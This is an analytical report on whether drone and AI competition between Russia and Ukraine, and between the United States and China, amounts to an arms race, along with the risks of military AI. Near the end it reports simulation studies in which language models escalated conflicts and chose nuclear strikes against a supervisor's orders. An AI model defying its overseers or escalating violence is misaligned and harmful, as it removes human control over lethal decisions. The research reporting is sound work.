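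One solution was to replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Jamming has no effect on the cable, which also carries a clear picture and works inside buildings. But these drones cost more, need larger batteries, are less agile and carry less explosive. An army would have little reason to accept these drawbacks unless it expected jamming, so the choice of fibre is evidence that it was reacting to the enemy.

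Ukrainian forces had fibre-optic drones as early as 2023 but dropped them in favour of AI guidance. Russia introduced its own in the summer of 2024. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, dates their first large-scale use to August 2024, in response to Ukraine's surprise attack on Russia's Kursk region. Russia deployed them en masse from early 2025, and OSW considers them one of Russia's key advantages in driving Ukrainian troops out of Kursk. Ukraine tested new fibre-optic drones in March 2025 and delivered the first to its forces in April.

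Ukraine's return to fibre is particularly good evidence that it was reacting to Russia. Ukraine had already tried fibre and chosen something else, so general technological progress can't easily explain the change. The obvious explanation is that Russia had shown how well fibre worked. The contest has continued since then. By November 2026 a Chinese company was selling reels of up to 100 kilometres in Russia, according to *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026).

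OSW calls fibre-optic control a technological regression because it revives a mid-20th-century method of guiding anti-tank missiles by cable. An analyst looking only for the most advanced AI would have missed the adoption of fibre-optic control, one of the most important moves of the war.

The other solution was onboard guidance, in which software recognises the target in the camera image and steers the drone over the last few hundred metres. The drone doesn't need its operator for this stage, so jamming no longer matters. In October 2025 OSW thought the technology needed more work before wide use, partly because of poor video quality. Russia was also working on it. Its Lancet attack drones carry Nvidia computing modules that recognise targets at the end of the flight (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, 2026).

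Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026. Some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, using systems that can run on a computer that costs about $100.

Onboard guidance is weaker evidence of reciprocity than fibre is. Russia began developing its autonomous systems in 2023, at about the time Ukraine chose AI over fibre, so the dates don't show that either side followed the other. Suitable computers were so cheap that both might have tried the idea anyway. Still, each had a strong reason to hurry, because the other was jamming its drones.

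### Reaction times

Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American think tank CNA, estimated that Russia and Ukraine were producing new drones and defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. CEPA reports that the war correspondent David Kirichenko put the usual cycle at a few months and the shortest at a few weeks.

Ukraine took longer to respond to fibre-optic drones. About eight months passed between Russia's first large-scale use and the first Ukrainian deliveries. A programmer can change a drone's radio settings quickly, but fibre requires new airframes and a supply of cable, about 90 per cent of which comes from China. An analyst who expected every response within three months would have wrongly concluded that Ukraine was not responding.

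The two sides also react differently. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Russia as slower to innovate but able to deploy a proven design in large numbers. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the war, likewise judged that in 2025 Russia led in scale and Ukraine in innovation. There is therefore no single answer to who has the technical lead.

### Other explanations for the growth

Design changes are strong evidence of mutual reaction, but the huge rise in output has several other possible causes.

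Most importantly, armies use up drones, so higher production may reflect heavier fighting. OSW attributes the demand for mass production mainly to losses at the front, and estimates that one Ukrainian brigade needs about 2,500 FPV drones a month. A hundred such brigades would use about three million a year. Making that many drones in a year would greatly enlarge a state's arsenal in peacetime, but in wartime the state may end the year with no more drones than it started with.

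Ukraine also uses drones to make up for shortages of artillery shells and soldiers. According to Ukrainian military sources cited by OSW, about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front that once needed dozens of soldiers in trenches. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine calls FPV drones "our asymmetric response to the enemy". On this account, Ukraine was reacting to Russian guns and tanks as well as to Russian drones. Such a reaction can still be part of an arms race, since Huntington allowed the two sides to have different kinds of forces.

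Foreign money and parts matter too. Ukraine's defence ministry credited the rise in orders to support from its partners and growth in its own industry, so the timing of a jump in orders may reflect when aid arrived rather than when Russia did something new. China made 98 per cent of the lightest drones that Ukraine imported in 2024, and Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Cheap Chinese parts would have helped both sides expand even if neither had been responding to the other.

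There is some direct evidence that Ukraine was reacting to the size of Russia's plans. According to RBC-Ukraine, when Ukraine's General Staff announced that Russia would build three million more FPV drones than in 2025, it also set out Ukraine's response, which included more automation, cooperation on electronic warfare and tens of thousands of ground robots a year to replace soldiers. The statement was public and also thanked foreign partners, so it is partly rhetoric, but outsiders can check whether the robots appear. There is less evidence that Russia bases its production on Ukraine's, because Russian planning documents are secret.

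### Can there be an arms race during a war?

Under Huntington's definition, Russia and Ukraine cannot be in an arms race because they are at war. Fenbert (2026) reports in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* that officials were still preparing for peace talks on 4 December 2026. The encyclopedia article *Arms Race and Disarmament* also describes arms races as generally "peacetime competitions".

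There are good reasons to count only peacetime arming as an arms race. Many scholars study arms races to find out whether they lead to war, and a race that starts after the fighting does is no use for that. Competitive arming is also much easier to recognise when neither side is replacing losses.

But suppose Russia and Ukraine signed a ceasefire and kept building, copying and countering each other's drones exactly as before. By Huntington's definition, which requires peacetime, an arms race would begin that day. Gray's 1971 definition avoids this odd result because it doesn't mention peace.

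The best term for this contest is *wartime arms race*. The word "wartime" signals that Huntington would have excluded the contest and that much of the production replaces losses.

### The verdict

From mid-2024 to December 2026, Russia and Ukraine were in a wartime arms race in battlefield drones and the means of stopping them. They are rivals, the weapons are plainly arms, and both sides' production grew many times faster than any normal rate. Each changed its designs in response to the other's.

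Confidence in a race in quality should be high, because the return to fibre is hard to explain in any other way. Confidence in a race in quantity should be only moderate, mainly because losses at the front, rather than mutual reaction, may have driven the growth in output. Ukraine was clearly building up in 2022 and 2023, but there is too little comparable information about Russian production in those years to judge whether there was a race.

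A ceasefire would be the best test of whether Russia and Ukraine are in a race in quantity. If drone production fell sharply on both sides once the losses stopped, most of the earlier growth probably went to replacing lost drones. If both kept expanding their arsenals and matching each other's plans, the case for a race would be much stronger. Russian documents that set production targets without regard to Ukrainian drones would weaken that case.

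### Is "security dilemma" a better concept?

Critics could object that sorting cases into these categories is futile because the categories overlap. States modernise with an eye on their rivals, and civilian technology ends up in weapons. *From the Archive* (2021), a reprinted essay on arms races, describes identifying cases as a fundamental problem that scholars have yet to solve. It points out that states which might fight each other naturally try to keep a favourable military balance. On this view, it would be simpler to drop the labels and speak of a security dilemma, the term Scharre prefers for military competition in AI.

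That would work poorly for Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine is arming because Russia invaded it, not because it misread a defensive Russian precaution. Better reassurance about Russia's intentions would not have made Ukraine's drones unnecessary, yet each side has been racing to counter the other's weapons.

The concept also doesn't separate Russia and Ukraine from the countries watching them. Kempkey and colleagues report that armed forces elsewhere have shifted spending to autonomous systems and defences against drones, but they accept that much of this may be parallel modernisation. Some of those countries may face a security dilemma with a neighbour, while others are only replacing weapons that no longer work well.

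The objection is right that some cases have no clear answer. Goertz devotes a chapter to grey zones in *Social Science Concepts and Measurement*, the revised edition of his book. Listing the conditions that a pair in the grey zone meets is more useful than forcing the pair into a category. For example, saying that two rivals are both arming fast, with evidence of reaction on only one side, tells a reader more than saying that they are "almost" in an arms race.

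## The United States and China classified, 2015 to 2026

The United States and China are rivals, so they easily meet one condition of an arms race. The other conditions need separate evidence for each activity. The three most important activities are work on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems), command software (programs that help officers sort intelligence, plan operations and choose targets) and autonomous drones.

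### Competition over the technology

The United States has a short lead over China in frontier models. In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre said the gap between the two countries' leading laboratories could be six to twelve months. The best Chinese models were still some months behind in late 2026.

Arbel and Tokson attribute this to how easily knowledge about AI spreads. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. American and Chinese firms also copy each other. DeepSeek built some versions of its reasoning model on Meta's open Llama models, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods. Leads last longer when they depend on manufacturing skill, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips.

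According to CEPA, the US private sector has twice as many AI researchers as China's and invests almost three times as much. Comparing only private investment probably overstates the American lead, because the state plays a bigger part in Chinese AI. The United States also has better access to advanced chips, but data centres need electricity too, and China is adding generating capacity much faster.

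Neither country clearly leads in adoption. Microsoft estimates that 31.3 per cent of working-age Americans use generative AI, and Digital Watch reports 515 million Chinese users, but these figures can't be compared because they come from different counts.

#### Export controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. This was a state act meant to slow a rival. The United States tightened the controls in December 2024, and a day later China responded by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons.

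The speed of the ban makes it some of the clearest evidence that the two states were reacting to each other, but they were exchanging trade restrictions. The dispute still has some bearing on military budgets. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War requests $48.7 billion for critical minerals, partly to reduce reliance on foreign markets, which is almost as much as it requests for drones.

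The American controls have also been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. This makes more sense as technological competition, in which a government also cares about its companies' sales and its own revenue, than as an all-out race in which it regards those chips as weapons.

#### The distillation dispute

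*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic had already described campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that involved more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

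People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation matters. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

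The involvement of security agencies shows that Washington sees frontier models as a matter of national power. But the accused companies were copying models to offer competing ones, mostly to civilian customers. Even if the American official is right, distillation explains how China keeps up in research and does not show that either state is arming.

### Modernisation on both sides

Chinese military writers use the term *intelligentised* warfare for fighting that uses AI throughout weapons, command and logistics. China's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". It gave a direction for modernisation but set no targets for the number or type of AI systems.

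*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined nearly 350 contracts for AI equipment that the Chinese armed forces and state-owned arms companies awarded in 2020. It estimated that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The purchases ranged from autonomous vehicles to software that predicts when equipment will need repair. The contracts show that Chinese military modernisation had gone beyond slogans, but public records leave out secret purchases, and records from a single year can't show how fast spending was growing.

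American programmes are much better documented, and the documents show that the Pentagon has struggled to turn drone plans into fielded drones. Its main attempt was Replicator, which began in 2023 and was meant to supply thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific (Breaking Defense, 2026). Replicator struggled to meet its targets, and in late 2025 the Pentagon moved it to Special Operations Command (DroneXL, 2026), and it became the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). By July 2026 Hegseth had ordered another change, putting offensive and defensive unmanned systems under a single manager who would report directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

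On 30 September Hegseth announced another body, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a four-star officer will lead it and that the armed forces are creating career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare. The command did not yet exist in December 2026. A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating, and the Pentagon planned to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

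The Pentagon has organised its drone effort in four different ways in just over three years. New career paths suggest that it intends to field drones in large numbers and keep them in service, but the repeated reorganisations suggest that it had not yet worked out how to do so.

Hegseth was more definite in his January 2026 AI strategy, where he wrote that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. A government in an arms race might reason this way, but much of the work the strategy covers is ordinary. The Department of War requested an extra $500 million for the strategy's priority projects in the 2027 financial year, to automate cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance. It requested far more, $46 billion, for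 computing infrastructure, saying that its scattered clusters of AI chips are inefficient and too expensive to sustain. That would be a reason to replace them even without competition from China.

### Growth in total defence budgets

The US defence budget rose from $609.3 billion in the 2017 financial year to $861.7 billion in 2025, according to the Department of Defense's *FY 2026 Program Acquisition Costs by Weapon System*. Consumer prices rose by about 30 per cent in that time, so the budget grew by roughly 1 per cent a year in real terms.

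SIPRI's inflation-adjusted figures for calendar years show a similar pattern. American military spending rose by 2.3 per cent in 2023 and 5.7 per cent in 2024, then fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, which returned it almost exactly to its 2022 level. China's military spending grew by an average of 6.8 per cent a year. Neither country reached Diehl's threshold of 8 per cent or Wallace's of 10 per cent.

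Buzan's test gives the same answer, because China's military spending was no higher as a share of GDP in 2025 than in 2016. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes its proposed annual budget as the largest in American history in real terms, but puts it at 3.22 per cent of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

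This could change in the 2027 financial year, which began in October 2026. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, puts the defence budget at $1.01 trillion for 2026 and the administration's request for 2027 at $1.45 trillion, 44 per cent more. The usual annual bills would provide $1.1 trillion of the request. The other $350 billion depends on *reconciliation*, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority.

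Congress has been reluctant to provide the $350 billion. Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, reports that House Republicans offered a framework with $60 billion for defence in July, and that the Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the November elections. Trump then urged senators to act before Democrats took control of Congress in January. CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"* reports that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said it was unclear whether his party had the votes.

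To show how much depends on that decision, the table compares three possible budgets for 2027 with the 2024 budget of $897.6 billion. It assumes inflation of about 3 per cent a year.

| What Congress provides for 2027 | Total | Average growth a year from 2024 | After inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regular request only | $1.10 trillion | 7% | About 4% |
| The regular request plus $60 billion | $1.16 trillion | 9% | About 6% |
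| The whole request | $1.45 trillion | 17% | About 14% |

American growth would exceed Diehl's threshold only with the whole request, and only on the version of the test that uses average growth, because the budget fell between 2024 and 2025. China would still be below it.

Even if Congress approved the full request, not all of the money would go on arms. The Department of War wants $36 billion of the reconciliation money for a programme called Warrior Ethos, mostly to repair barracks, family housing and other buildings. That is about twice what it wants for buying unmanned systems.

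### Spending on AI and autonomy

Total budgets can hide a race in one class of weapon, so this section next looks at AI and autonomy separately. No single series of American figures covers 2020 to 2027. For the early AI requests, the 2020 figure comes from Inside Defense, the 2021 figure from Federal News Network's *Trump budget projects doubling federal AI research spending by FY 2022*, the 2022 figure from Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Pentagon to spend $874 million on artificial intelligence* (2021), and the 2024 figure from Elkind's *Pentagon's $1.8 billion AI request keeps US in 'race to achieve superiority'* (2023). The 2023 request gave no figure for AI. From 2026 the most prominent figures are for autonomy and drones. Every figure in the table is a request, not a sum Congress enacted.

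| Financial year | Amount requested | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $927 million | AI and machine learning |
| 2021 | $841 million | AI |
| 2022 | $874 million | AI-related technologies |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI research, development and testing |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems |
| 2027 | $53.6 billion | Drones, their logistics and training, and defences against drones |
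| 2027 | $48.9 billion | AI infrastructure and other AI projects |

Much of the apparent rise in these figures comes from changes in what they count. For 2020 alone, the highest figure is ten times the lowest. The Pentagon requested $927 million for AI and later put that year's AI budget at $780 million. The Bloomberg Government estimate that Scharre used was about $5 billion. According to Bloomberg Government's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, the search returned 678 activities worth more than $7.9 billion when it also included the words "autonomy" and "autonomous".

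DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* reports that the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget request was the first with a separate section for autonomy. But *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) found that the money was spread across hundreds of programmes, many of which probably existed before anyone grouped them under that heading.

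The most misleading comparison is between DAWG's 2026 budget and its planned 2027 budget, which is more than 240 times as large. The budget was to rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the 2027 figure combines all of the department's unmanned efforts for the first time. The 2026 autonomy request of $13.4 billion is therefore a better starting point, and the 2027 figure is about four times that. Without the $14.4 billion for defences against drones, which the 2026 request may not have covered, spending would roughly triple.

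A tripling in one year would still be abnormal growth, but Congress has supported only a small part of it. In mid-2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, three committees each backed $1 billion for DAWG in the annual bills. They were not considering the other $53.6 billion, which depended on reconciliation. One Senate committee also wanted to restrict DAWG's funds and Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon delivered reports it owed Congress. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* included $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG.

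An arms race has to be sustained, and it is also unclear whether the growth would last. The Pentagon's acting comptroller called the reconciliation requests a "one-time plus up". Much of the previous year's drone funding also depended on one-off money, according to Defense One's *How drone warfare fares in the 2026 budget* (2025). The Senate committee objected to this way of budgeting and moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-off requests into its regular bill.

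China publishes no comparable budget line for military AI or drones. Without a later estimate made in the same way as the $1.6 billion estimate for 2020, an analyst can't say whether Chinese spending on these systems has been growing abnormally fast.

### Does Scharre's spending argument still hold?

Scharre argued in 2021 that AI took too small a share of the US defence budget for there to be an arms race. He repeated the argument in the interview with Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025 and published that December. Citing a Bloomberg count from a few years earlier, he put AI at about 1 per cent of the budget and said, "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority." He said the Pentagon's real priority was the F-35 fighter.

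The 2027 request would overturn that argument if Congress granted it in full. AI projects would take 3.4 per cent of the budget, and AI and drones together 7.1 per cent. The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for drones, compared with about $21 billion for the F-35. AI and drones together would receive $102.5 billion, about a tenth of the entire 2026 budget. If the Pentagon spent it all in one year, that money alone could raise total spending by Wallace's 10 per cent.

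The argument is much stronger when applied to what Congress has supported. The Senate committee's bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, about 0.6 per cent of the total, and $14 billion for the F-35. Some large drones probably appear elsewhere in the bill, so the true share is higher, but it is still far below the share in the request. By December 2026 the Pentagon wanted to make AI and drones a priority, but Congress had not yet agreed.

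Scharre's other argument, that the contest is an "adoption competition", depends less on budgets. If the US military is five or ten years behind the best civilian AI, a lead of six to twelve months for American laboratories makes no difference to it. The outcome depends on which military reorganises and experiments more effectively, and Scharre thought it unclear who had the advantage.

The history of Replicator and its successors supports this view, since the Pentagon has struggled to field drones rather than to invent them. The estimate of a five-year lag may still be right for weapons, but it already looks too pessimistic for office work, because the department gave its staff a current commercial chatbot two months after the interview. An adoption competition can still coexist with an arms race, because two armed forces can compete to adopt the same kind of weapon.

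### Is each side reacting to the other?

American documents often cite China. The Pentagon's 2022 request for AI named China as a country to deter, and the Senate Appropriations Committee put it first in a list of four adversaries whose behaviour its 2027 bill was meant to address. The best evidence of a response to China is Replicator. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it in August 2023 as a way to overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. The United States was answering ships and missiles with a different kind of weapon, drones, and was not evidently reacting to Chinese AI.

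By 2026 the Pentagon was giving a different reason for the same kind of programme. In Vincent's account of the speech announcing the new command, Hegseth drew his lesson from Ukraine and did not mention China. The drone budget request also cites "lessons learned from recent conflicts". A programme that continues while its justification changes probably has several causes. China may be the main one, with Ukraine as proof that cheap drones work, but the Pentagon could also be modernising in response to what every army has seen on the battlefield.

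The Chinese evidence is much thinner. In its 2019 white paper, China accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority" through technological innovation. The accusation came in a passage on how AI and other new technologies were changing military competition, so Chinese planners probably had the United States in mind. But the white paper did not link any Chinese AI programme to an American one. China has no equivalent of the American system of detailed budget justifications and public hearings, so outsiders seldom learn why its armed forces ordered a particular drone or enlarged an order.

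The timing does not support the case for an arms race either. The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to sort through drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. China published its national AI plan that July, too soon for a plan of that size to have been a response to Maven. The plan also dealt largely with the economy. On this evidence, both countries began their AI efforts for their own reasons. They could have started reacting to each other later, but showing that would require evidence that a Chinese decision changed after an American one, such as a larger drone order after the announcement of Replicator, and no public document provides it.

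Domestic pressures are also strong, especially in the United States. The largest part of the $350 billion request, $113 billion, would go to the industries that supply the armed forces, and the Department of War links it to the president's plan to revive American manufacturing. The war with Iran used up munitions that the Pentagon now has to replace. Technology companies also have influence. When he announced the new command, Hegseth also launched Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. Its co-directors include Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey of the drone maker Anduril, whose companies could profit from its conclusions.

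### The best case for calling it an arms race

*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues for using the term "arms race" more broadly. It distinguishes conventional arms races, in weapons that forces can deploy, from *latent* arms races, in the resources behind them, such as chips, computing power, industrial capacity and talent. A third category is existential races, in which governments think their survival is at stake. The thesis finds that US-China competition in AI has features of all three but is mainly a latent arms race.

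A good deal of evidence supports the view that the United States and China are in an arms race. The two governments have restricted each other's access to chips and minerals, and an American security agency has made an accusation against a Chinese AI company, which would once have been unusual. China's military spending has grown faster in each of the last three years. The Pentagon has asked for the largest drone budget in its history and is planning a command to use it. A race in quality need not raise total budgets, so ordinary growth in total spending does not rule one out. Chinese programmes are secret, so China could be reacting without any public evidence of it.

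The idea of a latent arms race is too broad. Chips and talent also produce medicines, cars and chatbots, so almost any industrial rivalry between hostile states would qualify. "Latent" also means that the arming has not yet happened. The competition is real, but "technological competition" describes it without implying that the two states are building up weapons.

### The best case against

The case against calling this an arms race rests on the two conditions that separate arms races from other rivalries, abnormally fast growth and mutual reaction. Neither side's total military spending has grown abnormally fast by Wallace's or Diehl's standards, and most of the steep increase in American drone spending has only been requested. Reactions to the other side are well documented in trade, partly documented in American military planning and hardly documented in Chinese military planning. This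 matters because Richardson's model produces no runaway growth if only one side reacts.

CEPA adds that dozens of private companies, guided by profit, do most of the work on AI. This argument is strong when applied to frontier models but weak when applied to drones, because armed forces buy drones as weapons even though private companies make them too.

Arbel and Tokson object instead that talk of a race can create one. Each government's investment looks aggressive to the other, which then invests more. If they are right, the rhetoric of 2026 could cause an arms race later, but it would not show that one had already begun.

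### The verdict for each activity

| Activity | Best description, 2015 to December 2026 | Confidence | Least certain point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Technological competition | High | Whether either state secretly directs the research for military use |
| Command software | Military modernisation with the rival in view | Moderate | How fast each side's software is improving |
| Autonomous drones | Arms competition, with a possible American build-up ahead | Low to moderate | How many drones China is buying, and why |

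The main actors in frontier models are companies selling to customers, and the American government has let a Chinese rival buy some of the chips it needs. State support and export controls make the competition fierce, but they don't make the models arms. The classification would change if either government took control of a leading laboratory's research to gain a military advantage.

Command software is harder to judge. Both countries are buying it with the other in mind, and it could greatly increase what their forces can do without a visible change in their budgets, so a race in quality is possible. But some of the American spending replaces inefficient computing and paperwork, and the details of the $2.4 billion request for "AI-enabled deterrence", the one most likely to reveal more, are classified. "Modernisation" is the safer label because neither abnormal growth nor mutual reaction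 has been established.

Autonomous drones come closest to an arms race. They are weapons, and the United States designed Replicator at least partly in response to Chinese forces. "Arms competition" fits better than plain modernisation because both states are improving forces they might use against each other in the Pacific. The term applies only if China is paying some attention to American programmes, which is likely but not proven. A full arms race would require China to be arming largely in reaction to the United States, so the chance that one was under way in autonomous drones by December 2026 is probably no better than one in four.

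Two developments would raise that estimate. First, Congress would have to fund the drone request and keep funding it in later years, and the Pentagon would have to take delivery of the drones. Second, China would have to order more drones of its own or change their designs in response. If only the first happens, the right term will be a one-sided American build-up. If Chinese deliveries also surge but nobody can establish why, it will be a mutual military build-up.

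## What each classification implies for war, safety and arms control

Whether the United States and China are in an arms race or only an arms competition matters to their governments if the two call for different behaviour. The usual argument for behaving differently is that arms races lead to war.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Researchers have tested this on disputes in which states threatened or used force, counting how many became wars with and without an arms race beforehand. The table compares Wallace's 1979 study, Diehl's reply to it, Sample's attempt to settle the argument, and the newer *mmb_war* data on mutual build-ups.

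| Study | Became wars after an arms race or build-up | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| *mmb_war*, 2025 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Wallace's result is so strong largely because of how he counted. He split the world wars into pairs of states, so one war could supply many cases of a race ending in war. His test could also count one-sided build-ups as races, and Diehl could not reproduce his index. Diehl's own study contains very few arms races, so one more war would have raised his figure from 23 per cent to 31. A gap as large as the one he found would arise by chance about three times in ten.

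Sample applied Diehl's measure to a larger set of 257 disputes involving major powers. The gap in that set would arise by chance about once in 3,000 times. Removing the most controversial pairs from the world wars made little difference. Sample also found that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had counted as ending peacefully were between states that went to war within five years. The *mmb_war* data extend the comparison to smaller states. A confrontation counts as a war in these data only if at least 1,000 people died in fighting between the two rivals.

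Across the three later results, between a fifth and a quarter of disputes that followed an arms race or build-up became wars, compared with about a tenth of other disputes. There is a link, but it is much weaker than Wallace thought. In *mmb_war*, 180 of the 200 wars began without a mutual build-up, so the absence of an arms race is little reassurance. These figures also don't measure the chance that an arms race will end in war, because they leave out races in which the rivals never threatened each other.

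It is less clear that arms races cause the wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious, and called for studies that took other influences into account. In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl took account of how long the states had been rivals, and found that arms races made war more likely only in the later stages of a rivalry. By then the states have usually been through several crises, and their hostility could be causing both the arming and the war. An arms race between new rivals is therefore less alarming than one between states with a long record of disputes.

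Arms races can at least affect when a war starts. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* describes how Hitler accepted in 1939 that Germany was losing the arms race to rivals with greater resources, and decided to risk a general war. Greek leaders considered attacking the Ottoman Empire in 1914 for a similar reason. In both cases the danger came from the side that expected to fall behind. But Hitler also wanted territory that other states would not give up, so the arms race explains the war's timing better than its cause.

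### When arming is the right choice

A state may be right to join an arms race even if arms races make war more likely. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself. If the state's surroundings are dangerous enough to require a build-up, arming is its best policy, even if it provokes a war. If the build-up is poorly suited to the situation, the resulting race makes the state less secure and war unnecessarily likely. The encyclopedia article *Arms race* lists other harms that Glaser found in such cases, including wasted resources and damaged political relations.

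Arming can make sense even if a rival responds in kind, depending on the weapon. Suppose a state buys 1,000 interceptors to shoot down drones, and its rival responds by buying 1,000 of its own. Both are better protected and neither finds it easier to attack, so the purchase makes sense. Now suppose the state buys 1,000 long-range drones that could destroy the rival's airfields in the first hour of a war. If the rival does the same, both become vulnerable to a surprise attack, and the state would have done better to hold back. But holding back looks much less attractive if the rival is going to buy such drones anyway.

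Whether weapons favour attack or defence therefore matters a great deal. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states are best off when defence has a large advantage, because they can deter attacks cheaply. As the advantage shifts towards attack, their welfare falls at first but later partly recovers. The harm done by a weapon that helps attackers slightly more than an existing one could therefore depend on how far the balance already favours attack.

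The right response also depends on the rival's motives. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state with military strength and clear resolve. An insecure state is harder to deal with, because the same measures may frighten it into arming further. Russia had already invaded Ukraine, so Ukraine had good reason to build drones even though Russia would build more. The choice is harder for the United States, because analysts disagree about whether China is mainly greedy or mainly insecure, and it could be both.

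Glaser's argument could also explain the war statistics. If dangerous surroundings lead states both to arm and to fight, arms races will often come before wars without causing them. A build-up is more likely to itself cause harm when domestic interests have distorted the decision to arm. For this reason, the part of the Pentagon's 2027 request that would go to arms suppliers deserves scrutiny, whether or not anyone calls the result an arms race.

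### Faster wars and untested weapons

Some dangers of military AI don't depend on an arms race. Scharre, who denied in 2021 that there was one, worried about two of these dangers.

The first risk is that wars could become too fast for people to control. Machines already make some defensive decisions, such as when to fire at rockets approaching a ship or a base, because people would be too slow. Rivals trying to match each other's speed could let machines make decisions in far more of their operations. Chinese writers have discussed a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat outpaces human decisions, and American writers have called much the same thing "hyperwar". Forces might then escalate a conflict before political leaders could decide whether to do so, and leaders would find it harder to stop the fighting.

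*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* compares this with stock markets, where automated trading in milliseconds has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too quickly. No regulator can halt a war, so states would have to agree on something similar themselves.

Command software may bring a related danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models made military and diplomatic decisions for imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. A 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues with 12 newer models found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning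 did not prevent it. Both experiments were simulations, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are poor evidence of how a current system would behave in a real headquarters, but they are a good reason to test one before relying on it.

Scharre's second worry is that armed forces will skip such tests. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. Developers had planned 103 tests of a condition called vortex ring state, in which a rotor loses lift as it descends into its own disturbed air. Under schedule pressure, they carried out 33. In April 2000 this condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager later said "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing all the testing they could.

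The Osprey aircraft is good evidence that armed forces take shortcuts, but not that rivals cause them to. Its developers were trying to meet a budget deadline, not to beat another country's aircraft into service. Ending an arms race would therefore not eliminate such shortcuts. Slow procurement does not prevent them either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first idea to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

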